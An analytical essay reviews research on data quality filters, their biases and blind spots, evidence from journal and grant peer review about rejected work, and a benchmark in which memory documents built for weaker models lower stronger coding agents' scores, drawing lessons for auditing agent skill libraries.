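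Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, give a reason to expect small and large models to differ in which hard examples they can use. They worked with preference data, which pairs a better response with a worse one, and found that the hardest pairs harmed training. A 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. Pairs that were easy for the small model were usually easy for the large one, and pairs that were too hard for the large model were usually too hard for the small one. The models therefore differ mostly on examples that are too hard for the small model but useful to the large one, and a filter tuned to the small model would discard these.

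Dropping hard examples can lower a model's performance. When Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on only the easier half of one dataset, it scored 14.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4% with all the data. Keeping 60% of the data raised the score to 28.6%. They attributed part of the drop to answers in the wrong format, and Gemma-2-9B's score barely fell, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

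Small models are more dependable when the choice is between whole datasets. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on the same ten datasets and compared their losses. Ranking the datasets by loss generally gave much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, though the smaller models took 175 times less computation to train. This was true even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance, so a model's losses can show which data helps with a task the model can't yet do. However, the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, predicted the larger models' results poorly on two question-answering tests.

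The small model's training settings also matter. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 datasets with a 125-million-parameter model and compared the result with the ranking from a billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. The two rankings often disagreed badly when the small model used a standard learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When it used a tiny learning rate, the rank correlation rose above 0.95.

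### From web pages to skills

A web filter mostly has to reject spam, keyword lists and broken text, which word counts can largely do. A curator of agent skills has to recognise good methods, including ones it couldn't have worked out itself. The success of fastText is not evidence that a weak model can do this. FineWeb even told Llama to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, so that its filter wouldn't favour highly technical pages. This is reasonable for a general web corpus, but technical material is what a strong agent's library needs most.

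Similarly, the ratio mechanism gives a rare and valuable type of document a high score only if the good set contains enough of it. If an advanced technique makes up 0.1% of the ordinary set and 0.01% of the good set, its ratio is 0.1, and it ranks below the casual forum posts in the toy case. A curator that scores new skills by their similarity to a few approved examples could score a rare, valuable skill too low for the same reason.

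Such mistakes do less harm in a large corpus. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes well-formed, informative pages that a DCLM-style classifier rated as having almost no chance of being good, yet models trained on DCLM's data still do well. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 80% of the pages about some technique. If the web has fifty such pages, about ten survive, and a model can still learn from them. But if an agent discovered the technique in only one trajectory, a curator with the same error rate has an 80% chance of discarding it. Wrongly keeping a bad skill in a library also does more harm than keeping a bad page in a corpus, because an executor reads so few skills at a time.

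Developers can also test a filter instead of trusting its judgement. DCLM trained a model on the output of each of many filters and kept the filter whose model had the best test scores. Its embedding classifier seemed at least as sensible as fastText, but it failed. The filters in use today passed such tests, so their record is little evidence of how well an untested small judge would do. Testing a skill takes much less compute than testing pretraining data, since an executor can try the skill on a few dozen tasks without any training. But a curator that adds a lesson after every task, with no held-out tasks to try it on, is like an untested filter.

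## What do quality filters systematically leave out?

A filter can pass its benchmarks and still reject some kinds of text far more often than others. Researchers find out which kinds by running the filter on text of known origin and comparing the scores. Two early studies did this with filters used for GPT-3 and other models of the early 2020s. Newer classifiers have replaced most of those filters, but the studies still show how to check what a filter leaves out.

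### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web text with a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from its published description. Their copy, a logistic regression on word counts, classified unseen text with 92% accuracy. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The articles are all one genre, and each school's address links its articles to census data on the area. The schools all used the same website template, so the sample isn't representative and probably omits the poorest schools.

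For 968 of the schools, they fitted a linear regression to the newspaper's average score, which can run from 0 to 1. Without the terms for school type and class size, it is

score = 0.076 − 0.069 · rural + 0.059 · degree + 0.010 · log₂(home value) + 0.006 · log₂(students)

where rural is the rural share of the county's population, degree is the share of local adults with a bachelor's degree, and home value is the local median. Doubling home values adds only 0.01, or one point in a hundred, but the effects add up. Compare a school of 250 students in a wholly rural county, where homes cost $150,000 and 20% of adults have degrees, with a school of 2,000 in a wholly urban county, where homes cost $600,000 and 60% have degrees. The equation puts the second school 13 points higher. GPT-3's developers sampled pages according to the score, so a low one made a page less likely to get in without ruling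 it out.

The full regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects on individual articles. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

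These differences might be acceptable if the score tracked some other kind of quality, so Gururangan and colleagues compared it with three. They found no detectable difference in score between about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, a sample big enough to show a large difference. On 12,100 English-language exam essays, the score correlated only 0.12 with the graders' marks, and the exam question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 69 points higher than essays on travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, the poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The result for news outlets is more worrying, because a filter for factual text could reasonably reject a play.

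### Whose web pages the filters removed

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used a much broader sample in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from it. Then they ran six quality filters and four English-detection filters on another page from each site. For most of the filters, they checked which pages would be removed if the filter dropped the lowest-scoring 10%, and which would remain if it kept only the top 10%. A filter that treated every group alike would remove 10% of each group's pages in the first case and keep 10% in the second.

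| The filter's examples of good text | Group with most pages removed | Group with most pages kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit (as for GPT-3) | Home inspectors, 33% | News correspondents, 38% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors, 31% | Game developers, 43% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters, 25% | News correspondents, 32% |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planners, 21% | Laureates, 35% |

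The groups that a quality filter favours largely depend on the examples of good text used to train it. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about people who have won prizes.

Privilege explains only part of the pattern. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored a little higher on five of the quality filters, but the study found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth. Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages on all ten filters. Location mattered most for the English detectors. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but full of names that the detector misidentified as foreign words.

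In occupations that a filter scored highly, pages with more of the occupation's own terms usually scored higher still, but in the lowest-scoring occupations those terms made no difference or lowered the score further. This finding has the clearest parallel in agent libraries, where a curator with the same flaw would be most likely to reject the most specialised lessons in the fields where its knowledge is weakest.

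*AboutMe* measures how often filters remove each group's pages, but not how often those removals are mistakes. A home inspector's page, for example, may contain only a list of prices and a telephone number, and a model would lose little by not training on it.

### The same page in Wikipedia style

Current datasets rely on newer classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, DCLM's fastText filter and those behind Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. Some older filtering remains, since DCLM's cleaning stage still includes a repetition rule from Gopher, one of the ten filters in *AboutMe*. For text in other languages, FineWeb2-HQ uses small neural networks that cover 20 languages (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*).

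Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three current classifiers by changing the style of web pages while trying to preserve their content. They had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. The classifiers then scored both versions of each page on the 0-to-5 scale for educational value.

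| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Mixtral's labels | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Nemotron's labels | 1.18 | 1.59 |

One of the pages was a customer's review of a rose and chocolate tea. It scored 0.52 as written and 2.76 once it had a heading and referred to "the user" instead of "I". The new score rounds to 3, so the rewritten review would pass FineWeb-Edu's cut-off.

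The paper is inconsistent about how many rejected pages would pass the filter after rewriting. Its abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its comparison of the three classifiers gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for the Mixtral-trained classifier. The only table of scores contains the averages above, so it can't be used to check either figure. The 6% seems more likely because it comes from the direct comparison. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of tokens.

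Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz present these pages as bad material that slips past the filter. But if the two versions of a page contain the same information, the classifier must be wrong about one of them, possibly the first. Some of the 6% may be informative pages that the filter rejects because of their casual style. The experiment doesn't show how many errors are of each kind.

It also doesn't fully isolate style. The instructions used to produce FineWeb-Edu's labels award points for coherence and clear writing, so the designers intended part of the rise. Qwen may also have dropped or added details in some of its 100,000 rewrites, despite its instructions.

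Turki and colleagues ran into a similar ambiguity when they trained a classifier on only Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and used it to select French text. A model trained on that selection scored higher on average than one trained on a French classifier's selection. The classifier may have learned something that good writing has in common across languages, or it may have learned formatting that the examples of good text in each language also share, such as Wikipedia's markup. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell which it was.

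Subject matter also affects current filters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb into 26 topics and scored 20,000 pages from each with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Science was among the highest-scoring topics, as expected of a filter for educational text, and a few topics were clearly over-represented at the usual cut-offs. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26 topics, so style doesn't only affect scores in informal subjects.

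### Errors that come from the teacher

A small classifier that learns from a large model's labels can also learn the large model's mistakes. To check the labels, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students in a language-processing course score 100 pages using the large model's instructions, with three students rating each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model that labelled FineWeb-Edu's training data.

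If Llama overrates pages, a classifier trained to reproduce its scores will overrate them too. The error would come from Llama, which is more than 600 times the size of the classifier, rather than from the classifier being small. A company that trains a cheap curator to copy a strong model's judgments takes the same risk. For example, a curator trained on GPT-5.4's choices between skills might learn to favour fluent general advice.

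The 0.77 figure is not very reliable. The study sampled from the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, and it sampled evenly across Llama's scores, although high scores are rare on the web. Some of the high scores were probably high by chance, so people would rate those pages lower even if Llama were right on average. An error of the same size on every page would be harmless, since a higher cut-off would correct it. The filter would have a blind spot only if the error were larger for some kinds of page than for others, and the study reports only the average.

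### What the trained model loses

All of these studies examine only what the filters remove. Showing that the exclusions matter requires training models with and without the excluded text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on web text in African American Language and in the mainstream variety of English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Only about 9 documents in a million in FineWeb-Edu were in African American Language, compared with 1,800 in a million in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. But they trained no models, so the effect on a model's ability to understand the dialect is still unknown.

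The dialect detector is also a weak point. The filter test used texts that the detector gave at least a 0.8 probability of being in the dialect. When native speakers checked texts from another web collection, they found features of the dialect in only 31% of those rated between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those rated above 0.9. Many of the texts that Deas and colleagues' detector got wrong were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter should probably reject. So the count of 13 out of 16 may partly reflect filters correctly rejecting junk.

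The evidence on topics is stronger. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or discussion forums. They trained billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens chosen in different ways. The baseline text had gone through only rule-based cleaning.

| Test | Baseline | FineWeb-Edu filter | FineWeb-Edu filter, rebalanced |
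| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30.3 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 62.2 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 71.3 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 49.9 | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| Average of nine tests | 51.6 | 54.2 | 56.2 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter raised scores on tests of school subjects and slightly lowered them on three tests of everyday knowledge. In the last column, Wettig and colleagues first fixed how much text to take from each topic and format, then used the same filter to pick the best pages within each. This recovered the losses on HellaSwag and PIQA and kept the gains elsewhere. Because they had tuned the proportions for MMLU and HellaSwag but not PIQA, the gain on PIQA is better evidence that the filter had removed something useful. The first two columns differ by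 only one or two points on the three everyday-knowledge tests, and a second training run might change those differences.

They also trained a model on random pages, matching the proportions of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter produces, and got 84% of the filter's average gain. FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore seems to help mainly by choosing certain kinds of page, and much less by finding the better pages of each kind. The figure for DCLM's filter was 35%, so that filter depends more on the individual page. The best mixture for HellaSwag alone had more pages about home, hobbies, fashion and beauty. *AboutMe* had found that fashion and home pages were among those the older filters removed most often.

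Filtering image data by language causes a similar problem. *FineVision* (2025), which describes an open dataset for models that process both images and text, cites a 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues. They found that keeping only images with English captions raised models' scores on Western-centred benchmarks but made them worse at understanding other cultures and at handling images from poorer groups.

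### Did the excluded text matter?

One argument for strict filtering is that average scores rose in Wettig and colleagues' experiments even without rebalancing. Results in other languages are similar. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers*, filtering raised the average score of billion-parameter models from 40.2% to 42.4% on Chinese tests and from 36.4% to 38.6% on Spanish ones. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports gains on Romanian translations of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that, in German, up to seven passes over a small, strictly filtered set worked better than one pass over a larger, less filtered one.

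These results show that what filters leave out is, on average, less useful for these tests than what they keep, but not that it is useless. A Romanian translation of an American exam doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at Romanian small talk, and few benchmarks contain any African American Language. A team that picks its filter by such scores has no reason to notice if the model gets worse at either.

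Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) challenge filtering more strongly in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models of several sizes on 670 million tokens of raw web crawl and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text until results stopped improving or they ran out of compute. They measured loss on three cleaner datasets, including FineWeb-Edu. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with four of the filters than with the raw crawl, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with no filter, even though most of the raw crawl wasn't in English. A model of that size also gained from additional pages whose words were in random order.

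Part of this result comes from scarcity. DCLM's full filter left about 14 million of the 670 million tokens, so a large model trained on the same few pages many times. But when Mohri and colleagues started from 10 billion tokens, large enough models also did better on the raw crawl than on data from a looser filter. They estimate that for DCLM's full 240-trillion-token crawl, training without a filter would start to give better results at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Filtering still helps when compute is limited. This also fits the German result, where the model saw the larger set only once and had little chance to learn from the weaker text.

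Testing filters on a 15-million-parameter model would make the removed text look harmful, even though a model 20 times larger could have learned from it. Similarly, some preference pairs were too hard for a small model but useful to a larger one. A curator's rejections therefore need to be tested on the agent that will use the library.

However, the tolerance for junk probably doesn't carry over to skills. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements that look like good text to do real damage, but they found few of them in a small check of the crawl. A wrong lesson in a skill library is usually that kind of statement.

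### Auditing a skill library

An equivalent audit of a skill library would start from every lesson the curator considered, including those it rejected. Each lesson needs labels for the type of task, the tool, the method and the agent that had the experience. The curator shouldn't supply these labels, because a model that doesn't recognise a method will also mislabel it. *AboutMe* took its labels from the owners of the websites, and here the agent that did the task could supply them.

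The audit would first produce a rejection rate for each group. The labels are correlated because strong agents usually get the harder tasks, so the audit would need a regression like the one for the school newspapers to separate the effect of the agent from that of the task. The regression should also include length and style, because they greatly affected the scores of articles and web pages.

Rejection rates alone can mislead, because some groups may simply produce worse lessons. What matters more is the share of useful lessons that the curator loses:

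loss = useful lessons rejected / all useful lessons

To estimate it, the auditor draws a random sample of kept and rejected lessons from each group and has the strong executor attempt tasks with and without them. Here is an invented example for two kinds of task:

| | Lookup formulas | Database queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lessons considered | 200 | 200 |
| Lessons rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Useful lessons among those kept | 80 | 80 |
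| Useful lessons among those rejected | 5 | 40 |
| Loss | 5 of 85 (6%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

The curator rejects half the lessons in each group, and 80% of the lessons it keeps from each are useful. It rejects a third of the useful lessons about databases, but neither the rejection rates nor an inspection of the library would show this.

*AboutMe* is a published example of the first part of such an audit, though it covers web pages and doesn't measure usefulness. The main experiments on agent skills had no set of rejected lessons to examine, because SkillLens gave each executor a single finished skill and the banking study saved a rule after every attempt.

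The full version would require many runs. Telling a loss of 10% from one of 30%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 60 useful lessons in each group by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Each lesson also needs several runs because executors' scores vary. An auditor could avoid most of these runs by restoring all the rejected lessons of one kind at once and checking whether the executor does better on tasks of that kind, but this would miss cases where good and bad lessons cancel out.

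The Wikipedia experiment suggests a check that takes even less work because it needs no executor. The auditor rewrites a sample of rejected lessons in the style of accepted ones, without changing the content, and resubmits them. If many are now accepted, the curator is judging the wording, and the auditor can test the newly accepted lessons first.

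## What do studies of human gatekeepers show about missed work?

Scientific journals already allow something like the half of such an audit that covers rejected work. Authors usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so researchers can check years later how it did.

An editor usually reads a manuscript first and may reject it immediately, which journals call a desk rejection. Otherwise, outside specialists review it, and the editor then decides whether to publish it.

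### The 14 most cited papers

Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals: *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), a Phys.org report that reprints the study's abstract. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts. Siler and colleagues used a paper's citations, the number of later papers that refer to it, as a rough measure of its quality.

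On average, the gatekeepers ranked papers sensibly. Rejected papers that editors had sent out for review gained more citations than those they had rejected without review. Papers with better reviewer scores also gained more citations, whether or not the journal accepted them. The pattern among rejected papers is more convincing, because none of them gained readers by appearing in the journal that judged them.

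The journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, roughly the top 2%, 12 of them without peer review. People usually take this to mean that editors can screen out poor work but fail to recognise outstanding work, or even avoid it.

With so few acceptances, however, chance alone could easily produce the same result. Suppose the journals had drawn their 62 papers at random from all those that were eventually published. The abstract counts 808 published papers, although 62 and 757 add up to 819. With 808, the probability of missing all 14 is (own calculation)

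P = (746/808) · (745/807) · … · (733/795) ≈ 0.32

With 819, it is 0.33. A lottery would therefore have missed all 14 about a third of the time and caught only one on average.

The 12 desk rejections among the top 14 aren't very surprising either. Of the 1,008 manuscripts, 722 (72%) were desk-rejected by at least one journal, so 14 picked at random would include about ten that had been desk-rejected. Twelve or more would occur about one time in five. A count that high would be somewhat less likely if desk-rejected manuscripts were less likely to be published at all, since the top 14 come only from published papers.

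By the same calculation, if an accepted paper had been twice as likely as a rejected one to reach the top 14, the journals would still have missed all 14 about 11% of the time. If it had been three times as likely, that figure would fall to 4%. The journals are therefore unlikely to have had great skill at spotting the very best papers, but they could have had a little. Appearing in *The Lancet* itself attracts citations, which gave accepted papers an advantage. This makes their absence from the top 14 slightly more surprising, but it still doesn't prove a bias against outstanding work.

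The journals may not have wanted those 14 papers anyway. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), writing as executive editor of the *BMJ*, says the journal's research editors select for qualities such as a paper's potential effect on clinical practice, rather than for citations. An excellent biotechnology study might be widely cited and still be unsuitable for a journal that practising doctors read. Bloom also separates the technical assessment of a study, which needs specialists, from the choice of what will interest a journal's readers, which editors routinely make themselves. A desk rejection is usually a judgement about what will interest readers.

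### A low error rate can hide a large loss

The most reassuring evidence comes from ecology. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) surveyed authors from 146 journals about where they had submitted each paper before it was published, and received 10,580 usable answers. Only 3.8% of rejected papers were later cited more than the median article in the journal that had rejected them.

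That is a demanding standard, since 78% of the rejected papers moved to a journal with a lower impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited) and so probably had fewer readers. The figure is also a share of rejections, so it is a poor measure of how much good work a journal loses. As an illustration, if the same share applied to the 757 rejected papers in the medical study, about 29 of them would have beaten the median accepted paper. Half of the 62 accepted papers, or 31, beat the median by definition. The journals would then have lost 29 of 60 above-median papers, or 48%, even though fewer than 4% of their rejections were wrong. The typical ecology journal in the survey lost far less, because it rejected only 15.7% of submissions.

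A curator that reads thousands of trajectories and keeps a few dozen lessons is closer in selectivity to *The Lancet* than to a typical ecology journal. It rejects so much that even a low error rate among its rejections could mean losing many useful lessons.

Paine and Fox also report that 9.2% of rejected papers became "high-impact", meaning that they reached the top tenth of the journal that finally published them. A tenth of any journal's papers are in its top tenth, so by this measure the rejected papers did almost as well as the other papers in those journals. Paine and Fox nevertheless present the 9.2% as a low error rate.

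Another of their results is stronger evidence of skill. Editors were only 23% as likely to desk-reject an eventual high-impact paper as an ordinary one, and 41% as likely to reject it after review. This suggests that a quick first reading can pick out good work, although the decision itself could have caused part of the difference, because acceptance by a prominent journal brings citations.

Paine and Fox's survey probably missed many rejections. Only 24.1% of authors replied, and the survey couldn't include papers that were never published. At the five journals where Paine and Fox could check, the reported rejection rates were only 58% to 71% of the true rates.

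Studies of single journals also find that editors do better than chance on average. Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, followed 507 submissions and set the average citation rate of the published papers at 1. The journal's own papers scored 1.6, and the rejected papers that other journals published scored 1.1. The gap was wider at *JASSS*, a journal of social simulation. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports an average of 34.4 citations for its articles and 13.7 for rejected papers that appeared in other journals. More than half of the rejected papers reached a journal with a higher impact factor, but only 38% of them gained more citations than *JASSS* articles from the same year. So the gap doesn't seem to come only from rejected papers ending up in obscure journals.

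It is less clear whether previously rejected papers do worse than others in the same journal. In ecology, papers that moved to a journal of similar standing received 16.3% fewer citations than the median paper there that had never been rejected. An earlier study by Calcagno and colleagues, which traced 80,748 bioscience articles, found that previously rejected papers were cited more. But Marginal Revolution's *Rejection is Good for Citation (maybe)* (2018) puts the advantage at roughly 7.5%, which could be less than one extra citation per paper. Authors often revise a paper after a rejection, so even a real advantage wouldn't show that the first journal had misjudged it.

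### Can editors predict which papers will be cited?

Editors deciding whether to accept a paper consider its likely influence as well as its fit and the space available. Schroter, Weber and colleagues tested only the forecasts of influence in *Evaluation of Editors' Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*. Ten *BMJ* editors privately predicted how often 530 manuscripts that had reached an editorial meeting would be cited, choosing among four categories: none, fewer than 10, 10 to 17 (around the journal's average), and more than 17. The researchers later compared these predictions with the actual counts.

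They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If an editor judges 50% of the papers correctly, and guesses with the same mix of categories would get 40% right, κ is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. The ten editors' values ranged from 0.02 to 0.27.

The editors put between 31% and 54% of manuscripts in the right category. About 57% of the published papers gained fewer than 10 citations, so an editor who always chose "fewer than 10" would have done about as well as the best of them, or slightly better. The exact figure depends on how many papers had no citations. Such an editor would have a kappa of 0 and never identify a highly cited paper.

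These manuscripts had already passed the editors' initial screening and gone out for review, and differences among them are harder to see than differences among all submissions. Accepted manuscripts did receive more citations, with a median of 12 compared with 5 for rejected ones. Some of that gap reflects the *BMJ*'s larger readership, but the editors' joint decisions may also have been better than their individual forecasts.

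Evidence from grants is more favourable to experts' judgement of the strongest proposals. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces a study of 137,215 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Among applicants with similar track records and institutions, projects with review scores one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) received about 15% fewer citations. The relationship was steepest among the best-scored projects, so the panels could tell good proposals from very good ones.

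The NIH study leaves out rejected proposals, but about 1% of the projects it covers had scores in the worse half and would normally have been rejected. Staff funded them as exceptions, and they turned out better than their scores implied. A second reader with the power to overrule the panel seems to have found some good work that the panel had undervalued.

### New ideas and close experts

Gatekeepers might be prone to overlooking novel work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short research proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, producing 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The evaluators worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

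A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical papers. They measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing its keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

Boudreau and colleagues found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. A straight-line estimate puts the gap between the least and the most novel proposal at 2.7 points, but the relationship wasn't linear. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty went with higher scores, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. The analysis used only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university. Novelty wasn't randomly assigned, so although the researchers controlled for topic, length and the applicant's publications,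 they couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

The result for expertise is firmer because the study assigned evaluators at random. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, and the most distant evaluators scored a proposal about one point higher than the closest ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think close experts notice more faults. Distance didn't make the scores more scattered, so the less expert evaluators were more generous without being noisier.

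If weak curators behave the same way, they would accept ordinary lessons with faults they can't see and judge unfamiliar lessons too harshly.

In archival data from the NIH, by contrast, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that reviewers favoured applicants in their own area but also judged them more accurately. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), covers almost 100,000 applications and counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited, but who differed in how many of those members were permanent. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones.

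Each additional related permanent member raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in the quality of the application. But the correlation between scores and quality was also more than 50% higher for these applicants. Li estimated that removing the influence of related reviewers would lower the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%. In the published version, Li concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

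The two studies reach different conclusions about whether closeness helps an applicant, perhaps because NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed proposals as a group. The studies also measured different things, since a reviewer can cite a scientist whose new proposal is far from the reviewer's own work. Their findings on accuracy are more alike. Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of true quality, but the closest experts' rankings differed from those of the larger groups by an average of 32 places out of 150. After a correction for individual quirks, the rankings diverged further for the best proposals, which suggests that experts saw differences among those proposals that others missed. If so, replacing a library's knowledgeable curator with a supposedly neutral but ignorant one could do more harm than good.

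Lenient review has drawbacks too. The Scientist reported on an analysis of *PNAS*, a journal that let members of the US National Academy of Sciences choose the reviewers for their own papers. Those papers received fewer citations on average than ordinary submissions, but the top tenth of them received more. The members were eminent scientists whose best work might have done well anyway, so the result doesn't show that lenient review finds more breakthroughs. It is consistent with the idea that strict review raises the average but excludes some of the best papers along with the worst.

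### Editors and curators

Desk rejection is probably the closest human counterpart to a weaker model's decision as a curator. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes it as one editor's quick decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a brief look at the paper. When several editors of the same journal screened the same submissions, they agreed only modestly, mainly because criteria such as novelty and likely interest are subjective. A curator that reads a long trajectory once and decides whether it contains anything new has similar problems.

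Human gatekeepers and model curators may also judge work by familiar signs instead of its quality. In July 2026, a team led by Sam Zhang and Aaron Clauset published an analysis of 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. Editors rejected about 83% of submissions to *Science* and 75% of those to *Science Advances* before review, according to CU Boulder's *Want to get published in a top-tier journal?* (2026). Manuscripts from the most prestigious institutions had an acceptance rate of 11.6%, compared with 3.4% for the least prestigious. The analysis can't show how much of the gap is due to bias, because the prestigious institutions may have sent better papers. The same ambiguity would arise if a library's curator knew which agent had produced each trajectory and kept more from a famous one.

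The comparison is weaker for what happens after a rejection. Other journals published 80% of the papers that the three medical journals rejected, whereas a discarded lesson rarely gets a second chance. The closest human equivalents to discarded lessons are the remaining 189 manuscripts, which either changed beyond recognition or were never published. Nobody knows whether any of them would have been among the most cited, and every study that follows rejected papers to publication has the same gap.

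Curators have one advantage over editors, which is that an executor can try a lesson the same day. Siler and colleagues had to wait about ten years for citations, which depend on fashion and a journal's reputation as well as on merit.

Human reviewers differ from weak curators most in ability. Reviewers aren't known to be less able than the authors they judge, and the evaluators in the grant experiment were far more experienced than the applicants, with an average of 101 publications, about ten times as many. The novelty penalty therefore came from people who were probably better researchers than those they marked down. The evaluators furthest from a proposal's field were the most like a weak curator, but even they were accomplished medical scientists.

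## What happens when stronger models inherit an old library?

A curator can suddenly fall behind the executor that uses its library if a company replaces that executor with a stronger model and leaves the library unchanged. The lessons still address the old model's mistakes, some of which the new model would never make.

### Five models with the same memory

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested this on agents that repair bugs in real software projects. Their benchmark has 99 repair tasks and a pool of 300 trajectories from earlier repairs, with a label that links each task to a related trajectory. The memory works in four steps:

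1. A language model reads each trajectory and fills in a form with the files, the functions, the root cause of the bug, the fix and the tests. Ordinary code turns the form into a document of about 270 tokens. The trajectories themselves run from 55,000 to 170,000.
2. For each new task, a search finds the five closest documents and a model picks one. It picked the labelled case for 66.7% of the tasks.
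3. The agent reads that document first and keeps it in context throughout.
4. If the agent's repair fails a test, the agent sees a longer record of the edits from the same trajectory. The system removes this record after one turn.

Chen and colleagues gave this memory to five Claude models. The table shows the percentage of the 99 tasks that each model solved in one run.

| Executor | No memory | Document only | Document and brief record (full REM) | Document and lasting record | Document from the labelled case |
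| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 23.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 32.3 | 31.3 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 47.5 | 43.4 | 50.5 |

The three weaker models gained between 1 and 4 points from the document, and only one of their twelve scores with memory fell below the no-memory baseline. All eight of the two strongest models' scores with memory fell below it, by 2.0 to 9.1 points. Opus 4.8 solved 39 tasks with the document alone, compared with 47 without memory.

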